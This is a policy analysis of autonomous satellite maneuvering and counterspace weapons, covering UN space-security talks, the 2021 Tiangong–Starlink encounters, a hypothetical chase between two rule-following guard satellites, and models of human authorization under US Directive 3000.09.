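Members of the military organization that the US tenets apply to can understand "professional manner" without a definition because they have training, written procedures and superiors who can discipline them. Software has none of this background, and no orbit is professional or unprofessional in itself.

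The phrase could apply to autonomous satellites if "professional" describes how an organization operates rather than how a particular burn looks. A professional operator tests its software, publishes paths where it can, watches for faults, answers messages and corrects mistakes. People do these things mostly before and after a maneuver, so a burn that nobody approved could still be part of a professional operation. Under this reading, the norm would require people to supervise the satellite but not to approve each burn. The drawback is that outsiders can see only some of this work. They would know whether the operator answered their message, but not whether it tested its software.

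A ban on threatening conduct is harder to translate because it depends on how others interpret a maneuver. An inspection satellite might pass 20 km from another country's missile-warning satellite in a quiet month, after its operator has given notice. Six months later, it might make the same pass without notice, the day after that country has put its forces on alert. The second pass would be far more alarming, even though the relative positions, speeds and burns would be the same.

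An engineer could give the software more information, such as a list of sensitive satellites and a setting for international tension that blocks close passes when tension is high. But somebody would have to keep the list current and decide when tension was high. The software would apply a judgment people had made a few hours or days earlier, which may be good enough if they remember to update it.

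Training a model to make the judgment instead would require examples of past approaches, each labeled as threatening or not, and governments would label them differently. The United States presumably regards its surveillance satellites' approaches to Chinese satellites as responsible, and China may not. Governments also disagree about which satellites deserve protection. Samson and West report that Russia and Iran argued in July 2025 that commercial satellites supporting military operations could be legitimate targets. Few delegations disputed this, but Britain, Austria, Canada and the Red Cross stressed that the law of armed conflict would still limit any attack. A Russian official and a Finnish one might therefore label the approach to ICEYE-X36 differently.

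The model would also have few examples to learn from, and a rival who knew roughly how it worked could keep maneuvers just within the range it classified as harmless. It might still be useful in an advisory role, warning a flight controller that a planned pass resembles earlier ones that drew complaints.

People aren't reliable judges of threats either, as the approach to ICEYE-X36 showed. Software at least behaves consistently, and other countries might find its maneuvers easier to interpret than a commander's if the operator disclosed the rule the software follows. But armed forces have reasons not to disclose it.

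The Secure World Foundation's proposal avoids much of the difficulty by relying on consent. Software on an approaching satellite doesn't need to predict whether the other side will feel threatened, because the other side has already agreed or refused. It can check a list of permissions as easily as it checks a distance. But rivals will rarely consent to an inspection of their military satellites, so the proposal would largely end such inspections, which Russia and the United States both conduct. The states whose behavior it would change most are therefore likely to resist it.

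### Whether UN talks have taken up AI

Diplomats have discussed preventing an arms race in space since 1978, and the subject has been on the agenda of the Conference on Disarmament since 1981. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega found in June 2025 that AI "has yet to be explicitly addressed" in these talks, and that the UN's high-level advisory body on AI had made no direct connection to space security. They suggested that the current working group add AI to its topics and cover it in its final report. States could also raise the subject in a General Assembly resolution.

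The working group's mandate is broad enough to cover this. According to the UN disarmament office's page *Open-ended working group on the prevention of an arms race*, the group is to recommend ways to prevent an arms race "in all its aspects". It replaced two earlier groups and has two five-day sessions a year from 2025 to 2028.

It has spent much of that time on procedure. West (2025) explains in *Open in Name Only* that the first session, in April 2025, was supposed to get states past their old disagreements. Delegations instead spent the whole week, and the first day of the July session, on procedural disputes, according to the Canadian Pugwash Group's *Remarks for WG on “Disruptive Technologies and their Implications for Conflict* (2025).

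Once the July 2025 session got under way, delegations debated how international law applies in space, the protection of civilian services, and the status of commercial satellites. Samson and West also list what the delegations avoided, including Golden Dome and the region between the Earth and the Moon. They don't list AI among either the topics discussed or those avoided.

The 2026 record looks similar. Neither the Secure World Foundation's statement to the July session nor PhilSA's account of the Philippine position mentions AI or autonomy. The second year of talks produced very little, according to Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026), which summarizes a Breaking Defense report. A delegation may well have raised AI in a speech or working paper that these accounts omit, but there is no sign that the group has made it a separate topic.

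The General Assembly has done more on military AI, but separately from space security. A United Nations summary of the First Committee's 2025 session lists AI and space security together as concerns about emerging military technology, but the committee's official list of drafts has them as separate resolutions. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the committee approved two of the AI drafts. A general one on AI in the military domain passed by 166 to 5, with five abstentions, and one on AI in nuclear weapons command systems passed by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions.

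*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the general resolution led to a meeting in Geneva in June 2026, the first under UN auspices on AI in the military domain. The space working group met there three weeks later. A third set of talks, on autonomous weapons, will continue until 2028 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

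UNIDIR's finding therefore still seems to hold at the end of 2026. Changing this will take more than a majority, because the United States and Russia both opposed the AI resolutions and could obstruct a working group that tries to proceed by consensus more easily than a vote.

### Norms of behavior or limits on weapons

The larger dispute in these talks is over what kind of rule to write. Australia, Canada, European states, Japan and Britain emphasize voluntary norms of behavior. Russia, China and many Global South states want a treaty, and Russia and China want it to limit weapons.

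Supporters of norms, who have included the United States, argue that voluntary measures are quicker to agree on and can build enough confidence for a treaty later. They also argue that a space weapon is difficult to define. In December 2020, the General Assembly adopted a British-led resolution on responsible behavior by 164 votes to 12, with six abstentions. A year later, it set up a working group on norms by 150 votes to 8, with seven abstentions.

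Russia opposed the second resolution in committee because it wanted the text to focus on preventing an arms race rather than on space security broadly, according to Payload's *UN Committee Votes “Yes” on Space Norms Resolution*. China also voted against it. The group finished in 2023 without agreeing on recommendations. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, cites papers that Russia and Iran submitted on the chair's draft.

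The case for weapons limits is that if the danger comes from weapons in orbit, asking their owners to behave responsibly does not remove it. In a joint statement in October 2026, Russia and Belarus opposed placing any kind of weapon in space and using or threatening force against space objects, as Vesti's *Россия и Белоруссия выступают против милитаризации в космосе* reports. That month, the First Committee again approved two related resolutions, one on practical measures against an arms race and one on not being the first to place weapons in space, according to Cao (2026), in *外交部：愿推动外空探索成果惠及全人类*.

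Recent events strengthen this argument. *A New Arms Race is Threatening to Take-off* (Deen, 2026) reports that US Air Force Secretary Meink said the United States would use its weapons in space to defend American forces. In December, US Admiral Samuel Paparo said that China had used a weapon from space for the first time and tried to conceal it, according to *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (Arete News, 2026). If both statements are accurate, a treaty against placing weapons in orbit would now require states to give up weapons they already have there, which is harder than promising not to deploy any.

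The two positions overlap more than the votes suggest. The EU wants new norms alongside future binding agreements, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns of rising threats in space* (2026). China's position paper, published by Xinhua as *关于加强外空治理的中国立场* (2026), supports a binding arms-control agreement but also "appropriate, feasible" confidence-building measures, including notices of launches and collision risks. The paper doesn't mention AI. The working group has accommodated both sides by covering many of the same subjects on two tracks, one for possible legal obligations and one for voluntary measures.

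### What each approach means for autonomous satellites

A ban on placing weapons in orbit needs no adjustment for autonomy. People decide to build and launch a weapon, and the state breaks the ban by placing it in orbit, whether an officer or a program would fire it. In this respect, weapons limits apply to autonomous systems better than most norms do.

It is hard to tell which satellites are weapons, since a servicing satellite could also serve as one. As servicing satellites become more autonomous, the difference may lie increasingly in their software, which an operator can replace in orbit without any change visible to a telescope. An inspection before launch would show what a satellite could physically do, but not what instructions it might later receive. A treaty that instead defined weapons by their intended use would depend on a state of mind, as a norm against threats does.

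Limits on weapons would also not cover some of the conduct that now alarms satellite operators. Kosmos 2612 approached ICEYE-X36 nine days after Vesti reported the joint statement. Nobody has shown that Kosmos 2612 carries a weapon, so a weapons ban might not have affected the approach, but a norm against close approaches without consent would have covered it.

Norms apply to satellites already in orbit, and operators can quickly write many norms into software. States can also revise a distance or a time limit without renegotiating a treaty. But an armed satellite can follow every norm for years and then attack. If it can do so without a new command, the other side loses the warning it might have had from radio traffic and preparations on the ground before an order.

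A legal dispute in the working group could determine how much either track can do about autonomy. In July 2025, Russia insisted that discussing how to interpret existing law, including due regard, would amount to revising it and was therefore outside the group's mandate. China agreed and said the group should ask whether conduct is legal, not whether it is responsible. Britain, Austria and the Netherlands replied that interpretation is a normal part of applying law.

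If Russia's view prevails, the group can't say what due regard requires of a state whose satellites maneuver autonomously. States could still propose new measures, and Türkiye's idea about high-risk maneuvers could cover burns that no person approved, without needing to mention AI. The 2026 program put the risks of close-approach operations on both tracks, so either side can raise the subject there. The group has four sessions left, or 20 working days, before its mandate ends in 2028.

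## Notice and consultation when satellites react within minutes

Notification and consultation take time, as a dispute between China and the United States shows. In 2021, China twice moved its crewed space station, Tiangong, to avoid Starlink satellites. China complained to the UN, the United States replied, and each government said the other had failed to contact it.

### From a burn to a diplomatic reply

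Pekingnology's *China Space Station conducted evasive manoeuvres to avoid collisions* (2021) reprints the note that China sent to the UN Secretary-General. Starlink-1095 had flown at about 555 km for more than a year, but between May 16 and June 24, 2021, it descended to about 382 km, some 8 km below the station. China moved the station to avoid it on July 1. China moved the station again on October 21 because Starlink-2305 was "continuously manoeuvring" and its "manoeuvre strategy was unknown".

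The astronomer Jonathan McDowell calculated the times of the burns and passes from public tracking data. The Space Review's *The Starlink-China Space Station near-collision* (2022) presents them alongside the diplomatic exchange. McDowell first estimated that the October pass would have been at a distance of 3 km if the station had not moved, as SpaceNews reported, and later revised the estimate to within 1 km.

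| Event | Time after the station's July burn | Time after its October burn |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted closest pass | 3 hours 25 minutes | 18 hours 44 minutes |
| China's note to the UN (December 3, 2021) | 155 days | 43 days |
| US reply (January 28, 2022) | 211 days | 99 days |
| China's public answer (February 10, 2022) | 224 days | 112 days |

The steps before the burns are harder to time because neither government has published when China's controllers detected the danger or how long they took to decide. SpaceX was checking its satellites' paths against Tiangong's. Bill Gerstenmaier, a SpaceX vice president, said in November 2021 that the company gave its information to the State Department, "but I don't know what happens after". US Space Command saw no significant probability of collision and sent China no emergency notice. If SpaceX did report either pass, the US government apparently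 did not forward the report to China.

The United States wrote in its reply, the US Mission to the UN in Vienna's *Note verbale datée du 28 janvier 2022* (2022), that it knew of no Chinese attempt to contact Space Command, SpaceX or any other American entity before China's note. Chinese spokesman Zhao Lijian disagreed, saying in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian’s Regular Press Conference on February 10, 2022* (2022) that Chinese authorities had e-mailed the American side several times "after the incidents" and received no answer. He also said that the United States had no right to set the threshold for an emergency alone, and offered a permanent communication mechanism. Two weeks later, American officials said in Breaking Defense's *US awaits answers after China cries foul over purported sat threat* (2022) that they had no record of any Chinese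 message and that China had done nothing to set up a hotline.

Both accounts could be true if the e-mails went to an address that nobody was reading. More importantly, Zhao did not claim that China had written before either burn. Neither side consulted the other in time to change a maneuver, even though 18 hours were available in October.

China's note relied on Article V of the Outer Space Treaty, which requires states to report dangers to astronauts "immediately". A delay of 155 days hardly meets that requirement. China did not ask for consultations under Article IX, and *Parameters to Assess Escalation Risks in Space* (Raju 2025) observes that no state has ever publicly invoked that provision.

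Automation probably contributed to China's uncertainty in October. In *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, Hejduk, Miller and other NASA and SpaceX staff and contractors explain how a Starlink satellite climbs to its working altitude. SpaceX sends it a planned route, and the satellite works out the burns needed to follow it. It can revise them until three hours ahead, and typically fires within about an hour of settling on a plan. If Starlink-2305 worked this way in 2021, SpaceX knew the planned route when China moved the station but could not have guaranteed the exact burns.

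The route would still have helped. SpaceX uploads predicted paths to Space-Track.org, and the State Department was urging China to register for a free account there. China began publishing the station's orbit daily on February 12, 2022.

The July encounter was more worrying in one respect, because McDowell found that Starlink-1095 also appeared to make a small avoidance burn at around the same time as the station. The burns did no harm, but they were the kind of simultaneous avoidance maneuvers OneWeb had feared that April.

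Each side has since complained about the other. China in Space's *China Lodges Informal Complaint Against Starlink, U.S. Commercial Satellite Constellations* reports that China raised the dangers of Starlink at an informal Security Council meeting on December 29, 2025. China cited the 2021 encounters again, according to SatNews. That same month, a Starlink executive complained that a Chinese launch had released nine satellites without coordination. One object from the launch passed 200 m from a Starlink satellite, according to IBTimes UK's *Starlink Executive Says China's Satellite Launch Lacked 'Coordination,' Risking Everyone in Space*.

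### A chase that nobody ordered

Tiangong's controllers had hours to respond, but two military satellites that react to each other automatically could go through several rounds of burns before anyone contacts the other side.

Suppose two rival states each keep a guard satellite in geostationary orbit. Call the satellites Hare and Hound. Hound flies 30 km behind Hare, and each carries a radar that measures distance. Each state has pre-authorized one rule.

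- **Hare:** if an object within 50 km is closing at more than 0.5 m/s, burn until the distance is growing at 1 m/s.
- **Hound:** if a satellite within 50 km changes course without notice, burn until closing on it at 1 m/s, to get a better look.

Each satellite needs five minutes to notice a change and finish its own burn. Hound now makes a routine station-keeping burn that happens to push it toward Hare at 1 m/s.

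| Minute | Burn | Distance | On the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hound, 1 m/s toward Hare | 30.0 km | Hound's controllers expected this burn; Hare's know nothing about it |
| 5 | Hare, 2 m/s away from Hound | 29.7 km | Hare's controllers get an alarm |
| 10 | Hound, 2 m/s after Hare | 30.0 km | Hound's controllers get an alarm |
| 15 | Hare, 2 m/s away | 29.7 km | Hare's duty officer calls the military command |
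| 20 | Hound, 2 m/s after Hare | 30.0 km | Hound's duty officer does the same |
| 30 | Hound, third burn in pursuit | 30.0 km | Both commands are discussing a rival that keeps maneuvering |
| 60 | Hound, sixth burn in pursuit | 30.0 km | One government has a message ready to send |

The times on the ground are invented, and assume a faster response than the 43 days China took to write to the UN. After an hour, Hare has used 12 m/s, about a quarter of what a geostationary satellite needs for a year of station-keeping, and Hound has used 13 m/s. Both satellites are about 21 km from where they would otherwise have been, and exactly as far apart as when they started. If they stopped burning, both would drift around the geostationary ring by more than four degrees a day, or over 3,000 km, past other operators' satellites.

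Neither program has malfunctioned. Hare's government can truthfully report that a foreign satellite approached Hare and then pursued it six times, and Hound's government that a neighboring satellite moved away after a routine burn and kept moving away. Each government leaves out its own satellite's rule, although the two rules together caused the chase.

Testing would probably not have revealed the problem. Each state could have simulated thousands of encounters with debris, or with an intruder that behaves as its engineers expect, and found nothing wrong. The chase appears only when the two rules interact, and neither state has the other's rule.

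### Reading intent from a burn

Hare's government must now decide what Hound is doing. Raju, a researcher at SIPRI, proposes four parameters for judging how escalatory an attack on a space system would appear: the target, the capability used, the effect, and the consequences for civilians and the environment.

An hour into the chase, the government knows only the target. Hound might carry a camera, a jammer or a weapon, and so far it has only made Hare use propellant. The assessment therefore depends heavily on what Hare is guarding. The chase would be a nuisance near a television satellite, but if Hare is protecting a satellite used for nuclear command or missile warning, the government might see a threat to its nuclear forces. Raju warns that an unannounced close approach to a nuclear command satellite could be seen this way even without an attack.

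None of the four parameters covers who or what chose the maneuver. That is reasonable in a tool for predicting how states will react, since states usually can't tell. But leaving out the source of the decision also means that an accident near the wrong satellite can appear as bad as a deliberate threat.

Governments also lack a baseline for comparison. Wan (2026) points out in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* that without one, the state making an unannounced maneuver and the state affected by it can judge it very differently. Ministries within one government may also disagree. Hare's civil space agency might suspect a software problem while its defense ministry prepares for an attack.

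*Movement as Meaning* (Fletcher-Jones, 2026), a paper from King's College London, looks for evidence of intent in how a satellite maneuvers. It uses a system that the choreographer Rudolf Laban developed to describe human movement. An analyst would record a satellite's direction, effort, tempo and relation to other satellites, as well as its change of orbit. The paper applies this method to close approaches by Russian satellites, to the Chinese satellite that towed away a dead one, and to an American mission that serviced a satellite with its operator's consent.

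A shared vocabulary would be useful because two analysts who both describe an approach as slow, indirect and interrupted by pauses can at least disagree about the same thing. But the method treats movement as a sign of intent, and the chase shows how that can mislead. Hound's burns are quick, direct and aimed at Hare, and they follow every move Hare makes. Almost anyone would call that hostile pursuit, yet the first burn was routine maintenance and the rest came from a rule about getting a better look.

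Similarly, China saw Starlink-1095 leave an orbit it had kept for a year, descend for weeks, and settle just below a crewed station. The headline of Global Times' *Two close encounters of Starlink satellites possibly aimed to test China’s sensibility* cites an expert's view that the encounters might have been a test of China's reactions. The satellite's track fits both that explanation and McDowell's, which was that SpaceX was lowering the satellite to dispose of it.

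A maneuver that nobody meant as a signal is still evidence of what a government allowed its software to do, and near whose satellites, though not of what the government wanted that day. If Hound's government learns how the chase alarmed its rival and leaves the rule unchanged, the next chase is stronger evidence, because it is partly the government's choice. A government that wants to probe a rival's defenses can also order an approach and blame the software.

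Fletcher-Jones's approach may be more useful to the people who design maneuvers than to those who interpret them. Roboticists already use Laban's system. An engineer could program an inspection satellite to approach slowly, off to one side, and stop at fixed distances, so that a worried observer has time to object. An attacker could copy this behavior but would have to give up speed.

### Publishing how a satellite will react

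Hound's state could have prevented alarm over the first burn by announcing it. Automatic reactions are harder to announce because nobody knows in advance when they will happen. The state can instead issue a standing notice that describes the rule the satellite follows. If both states had issued such notices, engineers on either side could have found the chase in a simulation.

Companies that want to avoid collisions lose little by disclosing how their satellites react, but a rival can exploit the information. Anyone who knows that Hare moves away from objects approaching faster than 0.5 m/s can make it leave its position by sending a cheap satellite toward it, or by feeding its radar a false echo, which uses none of the rival's propellant. If Hare changes its velocity by 2 m/s for each false alarm, 25 of them would use as much propellant as a year of station-keeping.

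A state could reduce this risk by publishing the limits of a satellite's automatic reaction while keeping its trigger secret. It might announce, for example, that Hare never burns toward another satellite and never makes more than one automatic burn before a person takes over. A rival would learn what it most needs to know without learning how to set Hare off. The rival could also check the promise whenever Hare reacts, though a good record doesn't prevent the state from changing the software later.

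### Exchanging plans between machines

Ormsbee wants "instantaneous consultations between non-human actors". The closest example so far is an experiment with Starling, a NASA swarm of four small satellites that plan their own maneuvers. Starling was due to launch into an orbit among the Starlink satellites, so NASA and SpaceX had to work out how two autonomous fleets could share an altitude.

Under the existing arrangement between NASA and Starlink, NASA's spacecraft hold course and Starlink's satellites move. This depends on NASA announcing its maneuvers a day ahead. Hejduk and colleagues call the problem "simply not resolvable" by existing means when both fleets decide on maneuvers late. Even if one side agrees to do all the dodging, the other may make a routine burn at the same moment.

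1. Each operator sends its satellites' predicted paths, including planned burns, to a computer on the ground.
2. The computer compares each new path with all the others and reports any conjunctions. Newman and Hejduk (2024), in *Automating Maneuvers*, give a target of under one minute, against the US military's eight-hour cycle.
3. Each serious conjunction appears on a shared board, where either operator can claim or refuse responsibility for it. Until one does, the board shows that neither has taken a position.
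4. The operator that claims it sends a new path that removes the danger without creating another. The other operator should keep to its published path until the satellites have passed.

The designers first considered a stricter version in which the computer would accept only safe paths, in order of arrival. They dropped it partly because whoever updated a path would discover the conjunction and have to move, which would give operators a reason to update less often. They also rejected a central authority that assigns each maneuver, because operators would have to reveal private details about their satellites. Newman and Hejduk doubt that even Europe, Japan, India and Australia could agree on one set of rules, let alone Russia and China.

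In March 2025, NASA reported that Starling had accepted responsibility for a conjunction with a Starlink satellite, then planned and carried out the maneuver autonomously. NASA says that arranging such a maneuver by phone and e-mail can take days.

The test was an easy one, however. Under the plan, it would count conjunctions well below the usual level of risk, people would handle the truly dangerous ones, and staff would stand by with a kill switch. NASA's account doesn't include the number of conjunctions the system handled or how quickly it returned its warnings. Both SpaceX and NASA also wanted the test to succeed.

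This qualifies as consultation because either side can still change its plan. It should work between rivals for ordinary traffic if they trust whoever runs the computer. SpaceX built and runs the prototype, and a Chinese operator may not want to send its plans to an American competitor. Newman and Hejduk suggest putting the computer in a neutral country and opening its log to everyone. The log would show who had claimed each conjunction, so regulators could check whether their own operators had behaved.

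It would help much less with Hare and Hound. Hound's operator could file the station-keeping burn, which would have prevented this chase, but it would be very unlikely to file a plan to inspect a rival's satellite.

A dishonest operator could also use the board to help attack a satellite. Claiming a conjunction asks the other satellite to stay on its path, which is what an attacker would want from a target. The same operator could file a false path, or forge a claim in someone else's name if the system didn't verify senders. In a milder abuse, an operator that needs only 12 hours to plan a burn can wait until one that needs 24 hours loses patience and moves. All of this would be visible in the log afterwards, which would deter companies whose satellites meet thousands of times a year, but not a state planning one attack.

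### Agreeing to hold still

The simplest default is for one satellite to maneuver while the other does nothing unusual. NASA has e-mailed China for years to propose this. In The Space Review's *Opening lines of communications for space safety*, Alvin Drew, NASA's director of space sustainability, described the message as "You hold still, we'll maneuver around you." China often didn't reply, and once it moved its satellite anyway, though no harm resulted. On October 1, 2025, China's space agency sent NASA such a message for the first time, offering to do the maneuver itself. It isn't clear whether this reflects a new policy or China's new need to protect large constellations of its own.

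As in ESA's exchange with SpaceX over Aeolus, there was no agreement on what a missing reply meant. A standing agreement could settle this by requiring whoever receives a request not to maneuver to comply, whether or not anyone has replied. Rivals could accept this more easily than the other remedies because it reveals almost nothing about their satellites, and each can check the other's compliance by tracking. E-mail is a poor way to deliver the request, though, because anyone who can forge a message from NASA could use it to keep a Chinese satellite from maneuvering.

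Guard satellites would need a different kind of agreement, since neither side sends a request before it reacts. States could agree that a satellite may make one automatic burn and must then coast until a person decides what to do next. The chase would end at minute 10, with Hound 30 km from Hare and closing at 1 m/s. Hound would not catch up, because a satellite that speeds up soon starts to fall behind. It would gain about 6.5 km on Hare over roughly three hours and then drop back. Adding this one line to each rule would give the two sides three hours to talk in place of an hour of pursuit.

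An attacker could exploit a target that has promised to coast, so the agreement would need an exception that allows a second burn if the other satellite's predicted path comes within, say, 5 km. In the example, Hound would never get closer than about 23 km, so the exception would not restart the chase. An attacker could still wait at 6 km without triggering the exception. An agreement to coast also would not help against a missile or laser attack, where the warning is too short for talks.

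### Calling people after the first burn

Three extra hours are useful only if the two sides can reach each other. Under Raju's proposal, the approaching state would announce its approach, and a state that felt threatened by an unannounced approach would have to tell the approaching state. The five permanent members of the Security Council could set up a common channel for these notices.

The first automatic burn could trigger such a notice. Hare's control center would immediately tell Hound's when the burn happened, what movement caused it, and that Hare was now coasting. People would then take over. An automatic receipt would prevent another argument like the one over whether China's e-mails had arrived.

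Operators often don't know whom to call. Josef Koller, who leads space safety for Amazon's constellation, estimated in 2025 that about 1,500 working satellites pass through its orbits, and said that Amazon had contact details for only half. When his team phoned a Korean operator about a possible collision, the person who answered said, "No, I didn't order anything from Amazon." A colleague who spoke Korean cleared up the confusion. Peng Zhang of GalaxySpace, a Chinese constellation company, also complained about missing contacts.

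Rivals have used hotlines in other fields, so this remedy could work between them, but it has risks. A notice reveals that a state has seen an approach and how soon it did so. A rival could move its satellite closer on successive days until the messages start, and so learn how well the other side's sensors work. It could also send false alarms until the people on duty stopped taking them seriously, or keep talking while its satellite continued to approach.

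The agreement to coast guards against that last trick, because a satellite that keeps burning during the talks visibly breaks the agreement. Even if nobody answers the call, Hare and Hound are still coasting, and each side has about three hours to reach someone.

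## Requiring human authorization for counterspace actions

Governments could require a person's approval before a satellite jams, blinds, seizes or destroys another. An agreement to coast after one burn works if the two satellites only fire their thrusters, but some satellites can also take these actions, and talks held afterwards can't restore a destroyed satellite.

### Which actions need approval

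The need for approval depends on whether anyone can reverse the action, whom it affects, and how long a person has to decide.

| Action | Reversible? | Effect on others | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying a satellite | No | Debris can threaten every operator near that altitude for years | Ample if planned; seconds to hours if used to stop an attack |
| Grappling a satellite | Partly; the arm can let go but may leave damage or a changed orbit | The owner loses control; a clumsy grab creates debris | Usually hours, because the approach is slow |
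| Dazzling a sensor with a laser | Usually, though a stronger beam does lasting damage | The owner loses images or missile warning | Ample if planned; seconds in reply |
| Jamming | Usually; it stops when the transmitter stops | Other users of the same frequencies may lose service | Ample if planned; seconds or minutes in reply |
| Following closely | Yes | The owner may spend propellant or prepare for an attack | Days |
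| Inspecting | Yes | The owner may take alarm | Days |
| Evasive burn | The orbit, yes; the propellant, no | Other operators' forecasts go out of date | Seconds to days |

Following or inspecting another satellite isn't a counterspace action in itself, but it can lead up to one. An evasive burn isn't one either, but it can be a response to one.

The case for requiring human approval is clearest for destroying a satellite, which is permanent and harms bystanders. It is weakest for evasive burns, because a satellite could be lost during the wait for approval, while a mistaken burn usually wastes only propellant.

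The time available for human approval depends mostly on which state starts. A state that initiates a counterspace action chooses when to act, so it can always get a person's approval first, even for jamming that takes effect instantly. Only a response has to be fast, so states could require a human decision for every counterspace action they initiate and debate the requirement only for responses. But states seldom agree on who started, and in the chase between Hare and Hound, both programs were responding.

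Reversibility isn't a reliable guide either. If someone dazzles an early-warning satellite for ten minutes, its sensor may recover fully, but during that time its owner might conclude that a nuclear attack has begun. A sensible rule would depend on the target as well as the action, and would require human approval for any deliberate interference with satellites used for missile warning or nuclear command.

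A rule requiring human authorization for the actions of "weapon satellites" would be hard to apply to dual-use spacecraft. A servicing satellite can double as a weapon, and a laser that measures distance can dazzle a camera, so owners could deny that the rule covered their satellites. A rule requiring authorization for contact without consent would be easier to apply. A refueling satellite could then dock automatically with a customer's satellite, but a person would have to approve before it grabbed anyone else's.

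It is unclear whether following another satellite closely counts as a counterspace action. A satellite that holds position 5 km from another has done nothing to it yet, but the other satellite's owner would have less time to respond to an attack. States could require human approval to come that close and a second approval for contact. Neither would cause much delay, since approaches take hours or days.

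### Four ways to authorize an action

Suppose a guard satellite is stationed near an early-warning satellite in geostationary orbit. The guard satellite can jam an intruder's radar or fire a projectile at it. An unidentified satellite 10 km away starts moving toward the early-warning satellite at 10 m/s and will arrive in about 17 minutes.

**Approval of each action.** The guard requests permission to jam, and an officer grants it in minute 4. In minute 10 the guard requests permission to fire. The officer judges each request on current evidence, which by minute 10 may include a call from the intruder's owner reporting a stuck thruster. But the guard needs a working link for both requests, so it can't fire if the link fails in minute 6.

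**Approval of the whole engagement.** In minute 4 the officer approves a plan, valid for 20 minutes, to jam this satellite now and fire if it comes within 2 km. The guard can carry it out without further contact, and would fire a little after minute 13. The officer has still decided on action against a particular satellite on a particular day. The situation could change after minute 4, so the approval has to name its target and expire soon.

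**Pre-authorization within limits.** Months earlier, a commander signed a rule that lets the guard jam, but never fire on, any object within 10 km that is closing faster than 5 m/s. The guard can therefore jam an object without anyone being awake to approve it. But the commander knew nothing about this intruder when signing the rule, which applies equally to an attacker and to a satellite with a stuck thruster.

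Under **supervision with a veto**, the guard announces that it will fire in two minutes unless someone stops it. This resembles the first design, except that the guard treats silence as approval, even if the officer is asleep, busy or cut off. A state could fix this by making the guard hold fire unless it keeps receiving a signal from the ground, but the guard would then need a link as much as it does under the first design.

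A single satellite can use several of these designs. Pre-authorization suits evasion and perhaps brief jamming, where a mistake usually does little harm. For firing, approval of the whole engagement seems best, because a human still judges the actual target and the satellite needs the communications link only once.

### What a satellite may do when it loses contact

A satellite's permissions could also change with circumstances. Oktenli proposes "authority contraction" for collision avoidance, a rule that software should be allowed to do less when data get older, position estimates get less certain, models give conflicting results, nobody knows whether the other object can maneuver, or communication fails. The software may still monitor, request new observations, work out options and carry out the safest response that people have already authorized for poor data. It shouldn't gain wider discretion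 "merely because time is running out."

Applied to the guard, the rule might have three levels.

- With good tracking and a working link, it may evade, cover its sensors and jam by itself, and fire with approval.
- With good tracking but no link, it may only evade and cover its sensors.
- With neither, it may only cover its sensors and hold its course.

There are two reasons for this: bad data make a mistake more likely, and losing the link makes one harder to correct, since nobody can tell the satellite about a ceasefire or a phone call from the intruder's owner. A guard satellite with its own radar may have excellent data but no link, in which case only the second reason applies.

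The military argument is against Oktenli's rule. A competent attacker will cut the link first, so a guard satellite that loses its authority to act along with its link is weakest when it most needs to act. An enemy could disarm a billion-dollar defense with a jammer. The June 2026 essay in The Space Review argues that with the link severed, autonomy is "the only option the satellite has to survive and complete its mission".

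That is a real drawback, but the opposite rule has a worse one. If a guard satellite were allowed to fire whenever it lost its link, an enemy, a third country or a broken antenna could trigger that permission. For example, a country that wanted two rivals to fight could jam one side's guard satellite.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since a state can pre-authorize evasion and other protective steps for a satellite that has lost contact. The essay also calls for limits on autonomy, with thresholds set in doctrine and hardware locks built in by manufacturers. It criticizes the Space Force's main doctrine document, from April 2025, for defining orbital warfare without specifying who may authorize an autonomous satellite to act.

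The disagreement is sharpest when force is the only useful defense and the guard satellite has already lost its link to controllers. Approval of a whole engagement helps if an officer gave it before the link failed. It doesn't help if the attacker jams the link before approaching, although the sudden loss of contact is a warning, and controllers may be able to reach the guard satellite through a relay satellite. A government has to decide whether it would rather lose some satellites or risk a shot that no human ordered.

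### What American policy requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a human in the loop. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither this version nor its 2012 predecessor makes clear what level is appropriate or who determines it.

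The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, individually or as a specific group, such as a formation of tanks. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself once someone has activated it. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon designed so that operators can intervene before it does unacceptable damage.

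The guard satellite would be semi-autonomous if an officer approved each action or a whole engagement. It would be operator-supervised if an officer monitored it and could veto its actions. It would be autonomous if an officer pre-authorized it to act against "any object within 10 km", because that phrase describes a general class of targets rather than a specific group.

The classification matters because some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The directive mentions space only when it defines a remotely operated platform, but nothing in it excludes satellites.

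- If the guard fires only at satellites an officer has selected, it needs no senior review.
- If it selects and fires at satellites under supervision, it probably needs none either. The directive exempts supervised weapons that defend deployed "remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles", and a satellite is arguably a vehicle.
- If it only jams, even without supervision, it is probably exempt. The directive exempts non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, provided the weapon also complies with a separate policy on non-lethal weapons.
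- If it selects and destroys satellites without supervision, it needs both reviews, unless the deputy secretary of defense waives them for an urgent military need.
- If a satellite is unarmed, the directive doesn't apply to it, however closely it follows another. Autonomous cyberattacks are also outside its scope.

The exempt weapons must still allow appropriate human judgment and pass testing. But the senior review would cover only a small part of what worries satellite operators. The exemption for supervised weapons also depends on how the military designs and intends to use a weapon, so a guard satellite built with a link that lets an operator veto its actions could still qualify as operator-supervised after an enemy had jammed the link.

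The directive does contain a limited form of Oktenli's rule. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. A satellite that can still stay within those limits doesn't have to stop merely because it loses contact.

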